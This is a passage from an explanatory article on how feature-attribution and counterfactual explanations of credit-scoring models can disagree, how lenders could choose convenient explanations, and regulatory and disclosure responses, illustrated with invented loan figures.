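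Relying on the leave-one-out score can be dangerous for a developer. Suppose the applicant really owes 1,500 euros and the software has misread the figure as 15,000. Correcting it doesn't change the refusal, because her income is still too low, so debt has a score of 0 and the error looks harmless. But if the software later misreads the debt of someone with a good income, that person may lose a loan because of the error. The Shapley values are more useful to the developer, since the −0.5 for debt is a reason to check the figure.

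### Choosing the reasons on a credit notice

Lenders in the United States have to make this kind of choice when they refuse credit, because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Caraker and colleagues warn that a lender who takes these reasons from a SHAP ranking could give different reasons after retraining the same model.

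The regulation's official commentary allows more than one way of choosing which reasons to give for a refusal based on a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The reasons are then the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either method.

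The two methods can name different main reasons. Here are invented scores for a system with a pass mark of 80:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| Debt | 15 | 30 | 27 |
| Credit history | 25 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 82 | 97 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 15 points short on debt and 8 on income, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 12 points short on debt and 20 on income, so income is the main reason. When a score is a sum of points for each feature, these shortfalls are the marginal Shapley values with the signs reversed, so the lender chooses a baseline by choosing which group to compare her with.

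Neither reason is reliable advice on how to pass. If the applicant raised her debt score to the level of those who barely passed, her total would be 75 and she would still fail. If she instead raised her income score to the average of all applicants, her total would be exactly 80 and she would pass. The two methods don't guarantee this result, because both measure only the distance from an average, not whether closing that gap would change the decision.

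The disagreement matters less if the notice gives several reasons. With only three factors, the lender could name both income and debt. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. With dozens of factors, the choice of group can therefore determine which factors she hears about.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A right to "an explanation" appears only in a recital, which lacks the same binding force. They expected that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle what the law requires.

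In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might meet the requirement by telling people to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

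That suggestion favours counterfactual explanations, but it does not rule out the problem in the loan example. A lender who varied one item at a time could truthfully tell the applicant that no change in her income or in her debt would have made a difference. She would not learn that changing both would have worked. The EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when Bordt and colleagues wrote, also provides for explanations of certain decisions based on high-risk systems (Article 86), but it does not specify which type.

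### Who benefits from the choice

Bordt and colleagues argue that the freedom to choose an explanation favours the party who supplies it. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as a developer debugging her own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank refusing a customer. The developer wants the most informative explanation she can get, but the bank has a reason to prefer one that gives the customer no grounds to contest the decision.

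The bank can influence the result through four choices: the explainer, the explainer's settings, the exact model, and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues show that these choices give it a lot of freedom. For each person in German Credit, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations of a typical model's decision. In an artificial dataset with two groups of people, changing the reference data from a person's own group to everyone moved almost all the SHAP credit from one feature to the other. In a breast cancer dataset, they found many counterfactuals that changed a single feature for a linear model, but none for a random forest with a similar error rate.

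These experiments show that a bank could choose a convenient explanation without breaking any technical rule, but not that banks do so. Some of the four choices are easier to abuse than others. A bank that changes its model to get better-looking explanations risks making worse lending decisions, whereas switching to another reference group after a complaint has almost no downside for the bank.

Bordt and colleagues add that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision, which makes explanations to some degree incontestable. The results from the review model are all consistent with the first claim, but the second holds only as long as the bank can avoid specifying which question its explanation answers. If the bank claims that the applicant's income alone guaranteed the refusal, a single approved applicant with the same income disproves it.

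They advise an examiner who can run the model to ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly. For the loan, four made-up applications reveal the whole rule: one that passes both tests, two that each fail a different one, and one that fails both. The examiner writes these applications herself, so the bank can't choose them to suit its interests.

This is good advice for an examiner, but applicants usually can't run the model. Direct testing also becomes harder as the number of features grows. An explanation can help an examiner decide which combinations to try, if she chooses the explainer. Bordt and colleagues leave open how much an examiner can establish just by running the model.

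### Fixing the question in advance

Another response is to take the choice away from the bank before any complaint arises. A regulator could require every lender to report, for example, the smallest set of changes that would lead to approval, or the applicant's shortfalls compared with people who were only just approved. Such a rule could work even if, as Bordt and colleagues would object, nobody can show that one choice is uniquely right. A fixed pass mark in an exam is partly arbitrary too, but it stops examiners from choosing a different one for each student.

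Fixing the question still leaves the bank some influence over the explanation. When several minimal changes would lead to approval, the rule must also specify which to report. The bank also designs the model, and Bordt and colleagues note that it can change the explanations by altering the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, without affecting any real decision. A required method therefore needs either a removal rule that uses only realistic applications or an examiner who also checks the model.

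A milder remedy is disclosure. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that report feature attributions:

1. the model and the output it explains
2. what counts as a feature, and how the weights are displayed
3. the baseline
4. the value function or the distribution of alterations
5. the path or the way of sampling combinations
6. the axioms that the method does and does not satisfy
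7. the approximation budget, random seeds and uncertainty
8. the result of a sanity check, such as whether the explanation changes when the model's parameters are randomised
9. a measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known failures that could apply

They also describe how to tell whether two explanations really conflict. We first check that both explain the same output with the same features, then compare their value functions and baselines, and finally measure the approximation error of each. We should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match. Many of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues counted would fail the second step. The conflict over "nice" passes, because the Shapley values and the leave-one-out scores come from the same eight exact outputs.

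The checklist would make it obvious that a lender had changed its reference group after a complaint. It would also have separated Hwang and colleagues' reruns from the other kinds of conflict, because it records the seeds and background data. However, it covers what the method computes, not who needs the answer or why. A lender could complete all ten items for the Shapley values of −0.5 and −0.5, and the applicant still wouldn't know that she has to fix both problems. A contrastive explanation would tell her, but the checklist covers only feature weights.

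Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several runs instead of one. This helps when the runs are noisy estimates of one quantity, but repeated runs of the lending rule with the same baseline would produce −0.5 and −0.5 every time. The lender, the auditor and the applicant would still have to choose an explanation by what they want to find out:

| Question | Explanation that answers it | Answer for the loan |
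|---|---|---|
| How much did each feature contribute, compared with a stated baseline? | Shapley values | Half of the difference each |
| What was enough for the refusal? | All minimal sufficient subsets | Income alone, and debt alone |
| Would changing only this feature have helped? | Leave-one-out score | No, for either feature |
| What has to change for approval? | Contrastive explanation, with amounts | Income and debt together |
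| Does the model use this feature at all? | Tests on many altered applications | Yes, it uses both |
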